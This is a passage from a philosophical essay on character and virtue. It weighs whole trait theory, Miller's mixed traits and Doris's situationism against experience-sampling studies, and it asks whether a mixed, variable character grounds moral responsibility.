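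The formula assumes that the ratings are independent, but real ones often aren't. If Ruth has a cold on Tuesday, it may lower all five of that day's ratings. If her 35 ratings carry only as much information as 15 independent ones, the reliability drops to about 0.84. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by spreading the ratings over more days, but not by asking Ruth the same question every ten minutes.

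A reliability of 0.93 for weekly averages is thus compatible with a correlation of 0.26 between single moments. Mischel's low correlations were between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in a different one, and averaging does not raise them. It improves prediction only for someone who cares about the average. An employer choosing a receptionist may care how friendly she is over a month, while a caller who reaches her on a bad afternoon has to deal with her state at that moment.

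### Some people vary more than others

Fleeson's 2001 studies found that people differ stably in their average behaviour, and also in how much their behaviour varies, how lopsided its distribution is, and how heavily that distribution is weighted towards extremes. For example, a man who is usually quiet but occasionally dominates the room has a lopsided distribution, and he will probably have one next month too. Fleeson checked this stability by splitting each participant's ratings into two halves and correlating the features of one half's distribution with those of the other's.

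Fleeson's explanation is that people differ in how strongly they react to their surroundings. For extraversion, he looked at the time of day and at how many other people were present. He found that someone whose extraversion varies a lot tends to be someone who reacts strongly to cues of this kind. The momentary deviation in the formula can then be split further:

d = b × c + r

Here c is how many people are around compared with the usual number, b is how strongly the person reacts to company, and r is everything else that moves her ratings up or down. Suppose c has a standard deviation of 1 and r has a variance of 0.36 for everyone. If Ruth's b is 0.8, her ratings have a variance of 0.64 + 0.36 and a standard deviation of 1.0. If her brother Omar's b is 0.2, his have a variance of 0.04 + 0.36 and a standard deviation of about 0.63. The two might have the same average, but Ruth livens up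 much more than Omar when guests arrive.

This matters for what counts as inconsistency. Ruth's ratings are scattered partly because of how much company affects her, which is a lasting fact about her, so the scatter doesn't show that she has less of a personality than Omar. The scale can also create differences in variability, since a person who averages 6.5 has little room to go higher. Fleeson leaves open whether variability is a sign of flexibility, incoherence or neither, and the answer surely depends on what a person is responding to. It is sensible to speak less at a funeral than at a party, but it would be hard to understand someone who spoke less because the carpet was green.

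### What produces the states

A distribution describes how Ruth behaves but does not explain it. If her extraversion were only the record of her extraverted moments, saying that she talks a lot because she is extraverted would mean only that she talks a lot because she talks a lot. Whole trait theory adds an explanation in the form of social-cognitive mechanisms, which are the ways people interpret what is happening, pursue goals and regulate themselves. These mechanisms cause the states that make up the distribution over time.

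*Against Reductivist Character Realism* quotes Fleeson and Jayawickreme's list of five kinds of process. A dinner with strangers can illustrate them, though the examples here are simplified:

- **Interpretative processes:** Ruth takes her neighbour's silence for shyness, so she starts a conversation. Had she taken it for hostility, she might have kept quiet.
- **Motivational processes:** She wants people at the table to like her, and being lively seems a good way to achieve that.
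- **Stability-inducing processes:** She is in the habit of introducing herself to everyone, and does so without deciding to.
- **Temporal processes:** She has just come from a cheerful phone call, and some of the liveliness carries over.
- **Random error:** Someone happens to mention the town where she grew up.

Omar, sitting across from her, may notice the same silence and want the same approval but think that listening is the best way to earn it. The theory can therefore explain why people act differently in the same setting, as well as why a person's behaviour changes between settings.

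The evidence is strongest for goals. Kira McCabe and Fleeson reported in 2012 that people's goals at the moment predicted 50 to 75 per cent of the variance in their states. This suggests that much seemingly erratic behaviour serves people's current purposes. Suppose Ruth's goals accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in her momentary deviations from her average. The standard deviation left unexplained would be 0.6 instead of 1.0, so a friend who knew what she was trying to do could predict her behaviour considerably better than one who knew only her average.

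However, goals can predict behaviour without explaining it. A woman who finds herself chatting happily may conclude that she was trying to have fun, in which case her behaviour shaped her report of the goal. Goals and behaviour can also have a common cause, since being at a party can lead people both to seek company and to talk. Goals and behaviour are still linked in these cases, but it is harder to say how much of the behaviour the goals produce.

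*Against Reductivist Character Realism* raises a more philosophical difficulty for any theory that builds traits out of smaller mental parts. Such a theory has to explain why each part belongs to one trait rather than another. Ruth's wish to be liked might make her talkative, which is extraverted, or make her agree with everyone, which is agreeable. A theorist who says the wish belongs to extraversion because it is an extraverted wish assumes what the theory was supposed to explain. If the theorist instead lists the parts of extraversion without mentioning extraversion, someone can probably find a person who has all the parts but lacks the trait, or who has the trait but lacks some of the parts.

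For ordinary traits, whole trait theory seems to have a decent answer to the charge of circularity. Researchers can identify an extraverted state by its content, such as talking a lot and taking the lead, before they know what caused it. A mechanism then belongs to extraversion insofar as it produces such states, and one mechanism can belong to several traits. Counterexamples are a bigger problem. A shop assistant who is talkative all day because she works on commission has a distribution centred well above the middle of the scale, but her friends may say that she isn't really an extravert. Fleeson and Jayawickreme could reply that she has the descriptive part of a high level of extraversion, produced by an unusual mechanism. That reply works fairly well for talkativeness, where people don't much mind about motives, but it would work less well for honesty. Whether distributions can capture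 moral traits at all needs separate evidence.

### The person or her surroundings

Fleeson and Jayawickreme rightly argue that something must explain lasting differences between people, but the explanation could lie outside the person. Suppose a bank clerk called Nadia sings in a choir. She always rates her extraversion 6 at choir and 2 at the bank, and every week she makes 10 ratings at choir and 25 at the bank. Her weekly average is always about 3.1 because her timetable stays the same. If the choir closed, her average would drop to 2.

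Nadia's case also shows why stable averages do not refute Doris. Someone with a loose collection of local traits and a regular life would have very steady weekly averages. The correlation of .9 is therefore compatible with either one broad tendency or many narrow ones.

In 2015, Fleeson and Mary Kate Law tested whether the stability of people's average behaviour comes from the people themselves or from the situations they meet. They brought participants into a laboratory repeatedly and chose the activities, so that participants' usual surroundings could not keep their averages steady. Observers rated their behaviour, which addressed the worry that self-ratings reflect private moods or a fixed self-image. Participants' behaviour still varied a good deal between occasions, and their averages were still stable, so Fleeson and Law attributed the stability largely to the participants.

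Their result makes the timetable an unlikely explanation for most of the stability. It counts less clearly against Doris, because people bring their narrow habits into the laboratory. If Nadia is lively whenever there is music and reserved whenever there is paperwork, she will behave the same way there, and her average over a mixed set of activities will reflect both habits. The study does support the claim most important to whole trait theory, that lasting differences in average behaviour come at least partly from the people themselves.

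Miller's theory instead locates the stability in a cluster of dispositions, and so in how a person would respond under given psychological conditions. Her average behaviour could change sharply while her mixed trait stayed the same, for instance during a year in which she had much more to feel guilty about. In whole trait theory, the distribution of her behaviour is itself part of the trait, so a lasting shift in her average would be a change in the trait even if the mechanisms behind it were the same. Conversely, two people may have identical distributions although one is lively out of affection and the other out of a fear of silence, and a theory like Miller's would attribute different traits to them. Both theories can still be right about the same person, since the dispositions Miller describes could be among the mechanisms that produce her states. The disagreement would then be about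 whether "trait" refers to the dispositions alone or also to the resulting pattern of behaviour.

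## Whether moral behaviour fits these models

Most of the evidence for whole trait theory concerns traits such as extraversion. In a talk on virtue, Fleeson and Jayawickreme described the traits studied so far as "not obviously virtues". Moral behaviour could easily be different, because people have more reason to hide dishonesty than shyness, and some virtues, such as forgiveness, need an occasion that may not come for weeks. If whole trait theory holds for morality, a person's honesty or kindness should vary a good deal from hour to hour around an average that stays much the same. If Miller is right, some of that variation should also follow the person's guilt, mood and other influences on the expression of mixed traits.

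### Virtue in everyday life

Bleidorn and Denissen (2015), in *Virtues in action*, followed 83 working mothers and fathers for ten days. The parents sent 4,342 reports of their behaviour by smartphone, about five a day each, some while at work and some while looking after their children. The level of virtue they reported varied widely, and it changed with their role and how they felt at the time. But each parent's average level of virtue was stable, and so were the amount it varied and the way it changed between the two roles.

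The stable differences between roles can be explained in more than one way. Suppose Tomas is patient with his children and curt with his colleagues, while Lena is the reverse. Their average patience could be identical. A whole trait theorist would say that different mechanisms produce their patience, whereas Doris would say that each has a local trait of patience. A study of two roles cannot show in which other situations either person would be patient. The link between moral behaviour and feelings fits Miller's view that moods affect how much people help, but people may also feel better because they have just behaved well.

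In *A foundation beam for studying morality from a personological point of view* (2015), Meindl and colleagues looked for consistency more directly by asking college students to report on their honesty, compassion and fairness over nine days. A 2025 handbook chapter, titled *Moral Character* like Miller's book, gives the main results. Reports of the same trait at different times on the same day correlated at .35 to .74, and averages from the two halves of the study correlated at .66 to .97. The chapter gives a correlation of only about .20 between two honesty tests in Hartshorne and May's research.

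The difference in consistency between the students and the schoolchildren is probably smaller than the correlations suggest. Two reports from the same afternoon often involve the same mood, place and companions, whereas Hartshorne and May compared different tests. The higher correlations between halves are also roughly what averaging should produce. If single reports correlate at .35, averages of ten independent reports should correlate at about .84. So the study supports stable averages in moral behaviour, as whole trait theory predicts, but provides less evidence about whether someone who is honest in one kind of situation is honest in another.

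Lisa Wagner and Fabian Gander covered many more traits in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*. They asked 199 German-speaking adults, most of them female students, to fill in a questionnaire about 24 character strengths and then rate each evening for two weeks how much they had shown each strength that day. The participants returned 2,386 daily reports. Wagner and Gander counted a strength as fitting whole trait theory if people's questionnaire scores correlated at .30 or more with their average daily ratings. They set this fairly low bar because they measured each daily strength with a single question, which makes the ratings less reliable.

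Eighteen of the 24 strengths met it. The exceptions were bravery, teamwork, fairness, leadership, forgiveness and self-regulation. People's ratings of their leadership, teamwork and spirituality changed more than average from day to day, while their ratings of their honesty and kindness changed less. This gives some support to the idea that honesty is a stable trait. But the 24 strengths also include humour and creativity, so the total of 18 is weaker evidence about morality than it seems. Wagner and Gander did not preregister their hypotheses and describe their analyses as exploratory.

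They explain some of the differences by how much each strength depends on the occasion. A person can be kind on almost any day, but she can forgive only if someone has wronged her. Experts had rated forgiveness, bravery, teamwork and leadership as the strengths that depend most on particular situations, and strengths of this kind varied more and matched the questionnaire less closely. This makes a low self-rating hard to interpret. A woman who reports showing no forgiveness today may have nursed a grudge, or she may have had nothing to forgive, in which case her answer is no evidence of how forgiving she is.

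### When virtue has an occasion

*Is Virtue Good for You?* shows why it matters how a person's behaviour varies between occasions. Its two preregistered studies cover compassion, patience and self-control, with 43,164 observations of 1,218 people. One sampled adolescents' experiences during daily life, and the other asked American adults to reconstruct their day. To test whether these virtues benefit the people who exercise them, the studies compared people with one another and each person with herself at other times. Among the adolescents, greater virtue was associated with greater well-being in both comparisons. Among the adults, it was associated with greater eudaimonic well-being, which concerns living a meaningful life, but its links with pleasant and unpleasant feelings were more complicated.

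The complication seems to come from the situations people were in. The adults' opportunities for compassion, patience and self-control tended to be difficult and unpleasant, though exercising the virtues seemed to help people cope. A father queuing with three tired toddlers may therefore report more patience than a man reading alone at home, even if the second man would be just as patient in the queue. A researcher can't tell how patient each man is from the average patience he showed without also knowing how often he had something to be patient about.

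In a master's thesis, *Everyday Virtue Expressions as a Function of Virtue Traits and Situational Affordances*, Hardin (2025) found little evidence that traits show more clearly in situations that give people an opportunity to act virtuously. Hardin identified which features of a situation provide such opportunities, then studied daily life to see whether people acted more in line with their traits when those features were present. For the most part, the effects of opportunities and traits simply added up. For example, suppose Asha is usually half a point more compassionate than Joel, and being with a crying friend raises both of them by a point. Asha is still half a point ahead, so the difference between them is no clearer than before.

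Hardin's result makes it harder to attribute low consistency to studies including too many irrelevant situations. The result is less of a problem for Miller, who expects people's helpfulness to depend on guilt, embarrassment and mood as well as on whether someone needs help. Bleidorn and Denissen came closest to the longitudinal test his theory needs, because they recorded how the parents felt. But a link between virtue and feelings in general is much less specific than the dispositions Miller describes.

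### What people can say about their own virtue

All these studies relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. Bollich, Doris and colleagues (2015), in *Eavesdropping on Character*, argue that such reports are a poor substitute for observing moral behaviour. People tend to see themselves favourably, and their self-image is most likely to be distorted when a trait is clearly good or bad. For example, people are usually more willing to admit that they were quiet at lunch than that they were cruel.

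A bias that affects everyone equally would do little harm to the correlations. If all the students overrated their honesty by one point, their rank order would stay the same. Bias is a bigger problem when some people consistently flatter themselves more than others. In the previous section's example of weekly averages, lasting differences between people had a variance of 0.36, and averages from different weeks correlated at .93. If three-quarters of this variance came from differences in self-flattery that were unrelated to how people actually behave, the weekly averages would still correlate at .93 with each other, but at only about .48 with people's true averages. Reported honesty can therefore be very stable even when it largely reflects how highly people think of themselves.

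Wagner and Gander's results give some reason to worry that people's self-ratings are biased. For nine of the 24 strengths, people's daily ratings matched the questionnaire score for a different strength more closely than the score for the same one. This should not happen if each measure picks out one trait. A general tendency to rate oneself highly could produce this pattern by blurring the differences between strengths. Strengths that really do occur together could also produce it, so it does not prove that the ratings are biased.

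Self-reports are more trustworthy about how a person changes. If a man always overrates his kindness by one point, the error cancels out when a researcher compares his ratings from Monday and Tuesday. But if he overrates himself more when he is cheerful, the error remains, which is a particular problem for studies that relate virtue to mood. People can also report things about their motives that nobody else can observe, though they can be wrong about those too.

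Other people's judgements can help check moral self-ratings. *Moral Character* reports that researchers have found moderate agreement between people's ratings of their own moral traits and the ratings others give them, and that different acquaintances of the same person also tend to agree. Acquaintances could share a false impression, especially if they gossip, but their agreement with self-ratings is hard to explain if those ratings measure only self-flattery.

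Bollich and colleagues went further and recorded people's behaviour. For one or two weekends, their 186 participants wore a device that recorded up to 50 seconds of sound every 9 to 18 minutes. Most were adults in a meditation trial, or women with breast cancer and their partners. Participants knew that researchers would study their daily behaviour, but not that morality was of special interest. Three coders listened for 14 kinds of behaviour, such as thanking, apologising, bragging and blaming, in 19,063 recordings that contained speech.

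People differed from one another in lasting ways. Their moral behaviour was about as stable as their use of articles, prepositions and other morally neutral words, and *Moral Character* reports correlations above .47. This is better evidence for stable moral behaviour than any of the diaries, because it could not have come from participants thinking well of themselves. Doris helped to write the paper, and the result is consistent with his view. He has always accepted that people behave similarly when similar situations recur, and people's weekends are often similar.

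Agreement between the coders ranged from .98 for apologies and .93 for gratitude to .38 for condescension and .10 for pessimism, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When participants were recorded on two weekends, the same coders listened to both. A coder who had decided that a man was condescending could therefore have heard condescension again a few weeks later, making him seem more stable than he was. This is unlikely to matter for apologies, which are easy to recognise. The recordings also could not capture silent acts such as cheating in a test, so they cannot show whether honesty is as stable as politeness.

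### A good average and a terrible act

Even if better studies showed that everyone's moral averages were perfectly stable, Doris would deny that this is enough for virtue. In passages of *Lack of Character* quoted in *Scepticism about virtue and the five-factor model of personality* (Paris, 2017), he points out that people often care about one particular act. A parent wants to know whether the nanny will abuse the children on Tuesday, and would find little comfort in hearing that she behaves well on average. Doris thinks virtue is supposed to provide this kind of assurance, so that even under heavy pressure "one can confidently predict what the virtuous person will not do".

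Paris replies that confidence comes in degrees. Nobody can be certain what another person will do, but people who know her well can make reasonable predictions from her past behaviour, and a realistic theory of virtue should not require more. This seems right about certainty, since parents leave their children with nannies they have chosen on the basis of experience and references. But how much confidence is enough depends on the stakes, so a parent can hire a nanny who is late one day in ten but not one who is violent one day in ten thousand.

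In 2017 Fleeson and his colleagues tried to show that averages can provide the assurance Doris wants. They granted him that a single heinous act is enough to disqualify someone from virtue, and used a computer simulation to argue that people with very good averages almost never commit one. They gave 10,000 imaginary people different average levels of compassion and had each of them perform 25,000 acts. How compassionate an act was depended only slightly on the person's average, with a correlation of .20, and otherwise on chance. In symbols:

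A = 0.2 × C + r

Here A is how compassionate the act is and C is the person's average level, both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The remainder, r, is the effect of the situation and everything else that influences the act. It follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.96, so a person's average accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in single acts.

The researchers counted the 21 worst of the 250 million acts as heinous. People in the bottom half for compassion committed 18 of them, and people a little above the middle committed the other three. The most compassionate 15 per cent committed none, although they would have committed about three if average compassion made no difference. A few people with very high average compassion did commit slightly less terrible acts. The researchers concluded, as *Against Reductivist Character Realism* also reports, that highly compassionate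 people are extremely unlikely to do anything heinous.

Heinous acts were extremely rare for everyone in the simulation, which makes the result less surprising. We can use the formula to calculate how much difference a good average makes to acts of different rarity. The table compares someone of average compassion with someone two standard deviations above average, in roughly the top 2 per cent.

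| Chance that an average person acts this badly on one occasion | Chance for the very compassionate person |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 3 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 22 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 4,300 |
| 1 in 25 million | about 1 in 260 million |

The last row is for the heinous acts. The very compassionate person is about ten times less likely to commit one, so Fleeson and his colleagues are right that a weak correlation can make a large difference to extreme acts. But even an average person would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of committing such an act across all 25,000 attempts, so most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that hardly anyone does such things.

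Situationists are more interested in the first row. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, as Paris describes them, the vast majority of participants gave another person what they had reason to think were deadly electric shocks. When a situation would lead half of ordinary people to do something terrible, a correlation of .20 implies that about a third of the most compassionate people would do it too. Doris was asking what virtuous people would do in such situations. The researchers also ran the simulation with a correlation of .35, which they considered more realistic, and the proportion fell to a little under a quarter. That is still far too high for anyone who needs to rely on such people.

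The simulation also does not allow for a person who is good in general but reliably terrible in one respect. A nanny might be gentle with everyone except one child, whom she hits whenever they are alone. Her average behaviour might still be excellent. In the simulation, r varies by chance, so nobody has a lasting disposition like hers. Fleeson and his colleagues suggest that patterned responses to situations would make heinous acts even rarer because there would be less randomness. That would be true of good patterns, but the nanny's pattern puts the child in danger. Because the simulation excludes such people by assumption, it cannot show whether they are common.

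We also can't learn from the simulation how to judge someone who combines many kindnesses with an atrocity. If a very compassionate person replaced one of her 25,000 acts with a heinous one, her average would fall by about 0.0003 of a standard deviation, too little to noticeably affect any ranking based on averages. A critic who thinks that one murder outweighs any number of favours is therefore right that an average is the wrong measure of virtue, even if murderers usually have bad averages.

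Whole trait theorists have a better answer, because their distributions also record a person's worst behaviour. They could say that a compassionate person needs a high average and must never fall below a certain level. But the evidence about worst behaviour is weaker. Paris reports an analysis that pooled fifteen experience-sampling studies of the Big Five and compared people's questionnaire scores with their behaviour over time. The scores correlated at .40 to .56 with people's averages, but at only .22 to .37 with the lowest levels they reached. Psychologists also cannot find out where the minimum for compassion should be by sampling behaviour, because that is a moral question. Doris can agree with whole trait theorists about every measurement and still set the minimum higher than they do.

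### What makes a disposition part of honesty

Even a full record of someone's behaviour does not fully explain the trait behind it. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* classes Miller's theory and whole trait theory as reductive because both explain a trait by smaller mental parts. It argues that both face the dilemma already described for extraversion. For honesty, they must explain why, for instance, the disposition not to lie to a friend belongs to honesty and not to compassion. The explanation is circular if it mentions honesty and open to counterexamples if it doesn't.

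The paper illustrates the risk of counterexamples with the monk John Cassian's story of visiting the hermits of the Egyptian desert. The hermits were famous for fasting, but one of them urged Cassian to keep eating after he was full. The hermit explained that he had already served six visitors a meal, eaten with each of them, and was still hungry. Cassian admired his self-control. Yet if temperance consists of dispositions to eat moderately and stop when one has had enough, the hermit's seven meals seem to show that he lacks it.

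Miller could answer that the hermit does have the disposition to eat moderately but that hospitality outweighed it that day, just as salt is still soluble when it fails to dissolve in water already saturated with salt. The hermit's usual fasting is good evidence for his temperance, and he would presumably resume it once his guests had left. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* considers the suggestion that he was acting from hospitality, and objects that temperance still seems to be present. Miller can agree, since he only has to deny that every meal a temperate person eats displays temperance.

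Cassian's admirers may add that the hermit was temperate in the way he feasted, since he ate for his guests' sake and could have stopped at any time. A reductive theorist could account for this by attributing to the hermit a lasting desire to control his appetite, and a disposition to eat or fast as that desire and the needs of others require. The paper objects that this goal is just the standard of temperance under another name, so the trait still explains his behaviour. It prefers a theory on which a trait's goal organises the smaller dispositions, much as a statue's shape organises the clay. But a goal is something a person wants, and Miller already includes desires in his clusters. If he allows one desire to govern the others, it is hard to say what the rival theory adds.

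Miller might respond by proposing a better list, so the paper also tests his careful account of generosity. He holds that a generous person must give something of value to her, be moved mainly by concern for others, and do more than morality requires. The paper offers Mother Teresa as a counterexample because she believed God required her to serve the poor. Another is Sergio, an invented restaurant owner who regularly gives to charity in amounts too small to matter much to him.

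Neither case is decisive. Miller's third condition is about whether the act goes beyond duty, and Mother Teresa could have been mistaken about what her duty was. Sergio's donations are small, but even a small sum has some value to the person giving it. Mrs Jellyby, from Dickens's *Bleak House*, is a harder case for Miller. She devotes herself to a project in Africa while her own children go hungry, and according to the paper she meets all his conditions without being generous. Miller offered them only as necessary conditions, so she does not refute him. But her case shows that a complete list would need a condition about giving sensibly, and it may be hard to state that condition without relying on an idea of what a generous person would do.

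Miller does not need a complete list, however. A friendship plausibly consists of how two people feel about and treat each other, even though nobody could list every combination that counts. Counterexamples to successive lists may show that the list is very long or has vague boundaries, but they do not show that the trait is something more than the dispositions. Miller would have to accept that his theory gives no procedure for recognising honesty, but he could still be right that honesty consists of dispositions.

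The dilemma is also less of a threat to the traits Miller attributes to most people. A disposition belongs to the mixed helping trait if it is a disposition to form beliefs or desires about helping. This isn't circular, because we can recognise helping without knowing anything about the trait. Nor can a counterexample show that the definition conflicts with ordinary understanding, because "mixed helping trait" is Miller's own term and people have no firm opinions about who has the trait, as they do about who is generous.

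Whole trait theorists can answer as they do for extraversion, by identifying honest behaviour before they look for its causes. They still have to say what makes the behaviour honest, since a person can return a lost wallet only because she fears being caught. They can reply that explaining honest behaviour is a different task from defining honesty, and that they may borrow the definition from ethics. This is a good reply as long as their measurements fit that definition. A researcher who counted only the hermit's meals, for example, would record one of his most admirable days as gluttony. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* recommends recording people's goals and how they see their situation as well as what they do, and whole trait theorists could adopt that advice without giving up their theory.

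## Whether a mixed and variable character is enough for moral agency

If these theories are broadly right, most people have lasting characters that are neither virtuous nor vicious and that affect their behaviour unevenly. That evidence about ordinary adults doesn't establish that hardly anyone deserves blame, though a sceptic may conclude this on the grounds that blame requires a firmer character. It also doesn't establish that having such a character is enough to make a being a moral agent, as an optimist may conclude.

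### An argument that most people escape blame

The sceptic's argument makes blame depend on character:

1. A person deserves blame for an act only if the act comes from a settled feature of her.
2. Most people have no global virtues or vices.
3. So most of what people do comes from no settled feature of them.
4. So most people do not deserve blame for most of what they do.

Schlee notes in *Responsibility for Character Traits* (2024) that David Hume argued for something like the first premise. That premise would explain why nobody blames a man whose arm spasms and knocks a child over, since the movement has nothing to do with his character.

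The third step follows from the second only if global virtues and vices are the only settled features a person can have. Doris and Miller accept the second premise, but Doris thinks people have stable local traits and Miller thinks they have mixed ones. Fleeson and Jayawickreme count the shape of a person's distribution and the mechanisms behind it among her settled features. So all of them reject the inference from the second step to the third. Philosophers who think that most people have global vices reject the second premise itself.

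Doris's answer may cover fewer acts than Miller's. Schlee argues, following Maria Alvarez, that nobody has a character trait that has never shown itself. If so, nobody can have a local trait for a kind of situation she has never met before. In the best-known of Milgram's obedience experiments, 26 of the 40 volunteers obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts, long after he had stopped responding. Few of them can have had a habit of obeying or refusing orders like these. Doris could reply that a local trait, like other dispositions, can exist before its first test. Miller needs this reply less, because a person brings her sensitivity to embarrassment or guilt into new situations.

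The second premise also needs care because people can have a trait that they fail to act on, as Brink argues in *Situationism, Responsibility, and Fair Opportunity* (2013). Most of Milgram's obedient volunteers were visibly anxious, which may mean that they were compassionate but that their deference to authority was stronger. Milgram himself thought the experiments showed that deference is a real and powerful trait. The possibility that a trait was present but outweighed is a good reason not to infer from someone's obedience that she has no compassion. But compassion that gives way to a polite instruction is too weak to be a virtue by Miller's standards, so the sceptic can keep the second premise.

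The first premise is harder to defend. Suppose the accountant who hid a loss from her client had been honest for thirty years before that. The client will still blame her, although the act did not come from a settled trait of dishonesty. The sceptic could say that it came from some other lasting feature, such as her fear of looking incompetent. But if any lasting feature counts, almost every intentional act comes from one, and the argument no longer excuses most people. If only a virtue or vice counts, the premise implies that the accountant's past honesty excuses her, which is hard to believe.

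### An argument that such a character suffices

The optimist's argument runs the other way:

1. Most adults are moral agents.
2. Most adults have mixed and variable characters.
3. So a mixed and variable character is sufficient for moral agency.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow from them. If 95 per cent of adults are moral agents and 90 per cent have mixed and variable characters, at least 85 per cent fit both descriptions. This overlap shows that moral agency is compatible with a mixed and variable character, but not that such a character is enough for moral agency.

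Adults with mixed and variable characters can also recognize reasons against what they are doing and act on those reasons, and these abilities might be what makes them moral agents. A survey of ordinary adults cannot show whether the abilities or the character makes them agents, because nearly everyone in it has both.

The philosopher Angela Smith thinks people can be responsible for attitudes they did not choose. Schlee reports that Smith still accepts that animals and small children can have bad dispositions without being blameworthy.

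Someone who thinks such a character is enough for moral agency might defend the view as an explanation rather than a statistical inference. Others could hardly reason with a person or hold him to anything if his conduct had no lasting pattern, so perhaps character explains why people are answerable for what they do. But this would show at most that moral agency requires some lasting pattern. To test whether the pattern is enough, we need cases in which it stays the same while its causes differ.

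### Three people who keep 70 per cent of their promises

In a hypothetical case, Clara, Dev and Iris each make 500 small promises a year. Each is rested when 60 per cent of the promises fall due and tired when the other 40 per cent do.

- **Clara** thinks about what she has promised, who is relying on her and what else she could be doing. She keeps 90 per cent of her promises when she is rested. When she is tired she often gives way, and keeps only 40 per cent.
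- **Dev** obeys a weighted die. When he is rested he rolls one that comes up "keep" nine times in ten, and when he is tired he rolls another that comes up "keep" four times in ten. He cannot do anything except what the die dictates.
- **Iris** follows a schedule drawn up by a hidden handler, who controls her through a device in her brain. The handler has copied the schedule from the record of someone like Clara. Iris does not know that he exists.

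All three keep the same share of their promises:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70

Each therefore keeps about 350 promises a year, and chance will rarely change the total by more than 20. Their averages are equally stable, their behaviour varies equally from one occasion to the next, and tiredness affects them all equally. A researcher who had only records of their behaviour and how tired they were could not tell which was which.

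Suppose also that the same process governs everything else each of them does. If Clara leaves a friend waiting at a station, he can reasonably blame her, because she knew he was waiting, saw that this was a reason to go, and could have gone. If Dev left him there, the friend could complain, but nothing he said would ever affect what Dev did. If Iris left him there, his complaint would be against the handler.

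This depends on the details. If Dev could throw the dice away, he would deserve blame for letting them decide, just as a surgeon would for tossing a coin over whether to operate. If the handler only sent Iris suggestions she was free to ignore, she would be as responsible as anyone else who takes bad advice.

We could tell them apart by changing the reasons while keeping the tiredness the same. Suppose that on a tired evening the promise is to drive a friend to hospital instead of to return a book. Clara might then keep 95 per cent of such promises instead of 40, while Dev would still keep 40 per cent. Iris's rate would change only if the handler revised the schedule, and then the handler would be the one responding to the friend's need. The important difference between them therefore lies partly in what they would do in circumstances that may never arise, and a record of what they have done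 can leave it out entirely.

### What the mechanisms and motives add

Fleeson and Jayawickreme could fairly object that the three do not have the same trait, because a distribution is only the descriptive part of a trait. The mechanisms behind their behaviour are quite different. Clara interprets a promise as giving her friend a claim on her, wants to honour it, and has habits, such as writing promises down, that make her more reliable. Something close to what whole trait theory calls random error determines what Dev does each time. Iris's handler does the interpreting and planning for her.

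So whole trait theory can distinguish the cases, but the mechanisms it describes do not have to involve understanding moral reasons. The dog that is savage near its food bowl interprets an approaching hand as a threat, has the goal of keeping the food, and growls partly from habit. If a lasting pattern and mechanisms of this kind were enough for moral agency, the dog would deserve blame for biting.

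Miller's theory comes closer, because a mixed trait consists of dispositions to form beliefs and desires about something that matters morally. Clara is disposed to believe that she ought to keep her promises and to want to keep them. She is also disposed to want to stay at home when she is tired and thinks her friend will forgive her. Dev has none of these dispositions if the die controls his behaviour directly. The mixed cheating trait includes the belief that cheating is wrong, so anyone who has it accepts at least one moral reason not to cheat.

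But a being could have such beliefs and desires without being able to weigh one against another. For months, a three-year-old might want to comfort her crying brother when she is cheerful and to grab his toys when she is tired, while believing that grabbing is wrong because her parents say so. Her dispositions are lasting, and they are partly good and partly bad, but she does not yet deserve the blame an adult would. Miller's claims are about adults, so he need not say that she has a mixed trait, but his definition of a trait as a cluster of dispositions does not exclude her.

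The defender can avoid such cases by defining character to include more. Brink describes a strand of social psychology in which character is a complex set of dispositions to notice certain aspects of a situation, feel certain emotions and react appropriately. If having a character means being able to notice moral reasons and act on them, character may well be enough for agency. But mixture and variability play no role in this version of the claim, since a saint with the same abilities and a perfect record would be just as much a moral agent as Clara.

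### Three accounts of responsibility

Schlee compares three accounts of what connects people to their acts closely enough for blame. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look for a kind of control, Matthew Talbert for the judgements an act expresses, and George Sher for an origin in the agent's psychology. Schlee uses these accounts to ask whether people are responsible for having and developing their traits, which is different from asking whether traits make someone a moral agent. But her test also shows how large a role each account gives character.

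In one of the best-known situationist experiments, in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent seminary students across a campus to give a talk, which for some of them was about the parable of the Good Samaritan. On the way they passed a man slumped in a doorway who seemed to need medical help. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent helped, compared with 45 per cent of those who were on time and 10 per cent of those who were late. Suppose Peter was one of the late students and walked past.

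On Fischer and Ravizza's account, Peter is responsible for his act if the mechanism that led to it, such as ordinary deliberation, was his own and was moderately responsive to reasons. The first condition rules out hypnosis and brainwashing. To meet the second, he must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. He does not have to act on every reason he recognises, as long as the same kind of mechanism would lead him to act differently in some possible situation where he had sufficient reason to.

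The understandable pattern matters because one sensible reaction proves little. Schlee describes a thief who would pay for a book if it cost exactly $4,000 but would steal it at any other price, including $4,001. The thief responds to the price, but nobody can see why $4,000 should count as a reason to pay when other prices do not.

A mixed trait can help Peter meet these conditions. If his empathy makes him notice that people are in pain and want to help them, it makes him more receptive to moral reasons. Other parts of the trait do not have this effect. Pleasant smells may make shoppers more helpful, but as Warmke points out in *Responsibility and Situationism* (2022), the smell of cookies is not a reason to help. A person could be consistently sensitive to smells, noise and moods without ever responding to anyone's need. Fischer and Ravizza could not count that sensitivity towards her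 agency.

Schlee finds that their account can explain how people are responsible for developing broad traits, such as general honesty, but has difficulty explaining responsibility for developing mixed ones. Someone may know that telling the truth tends to make her more honest, but she can hardly know how one truthful answer will alter dozens of small dispositions. The account also can't explain responsibility for simply having a trait, because people do not have their traits for reasons. These problems concern responsibility for character. They do not make Peter less responsible for walking past, because he can see that a man needs help without knowing how his own helping trait works.

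Talbert thinks an act is blameworthy when it expresses an objectionable evaluative judgement, meaning one about what counts as a reason and how much it counts. Peter can therefore be blameworthy without believing that he is doing wrong. If he sees that the man needs help and hurries on, he treats the man's need as less important than being punctual, and others can blame him for that. If he never notices the man, walking past expresses no such judgement.

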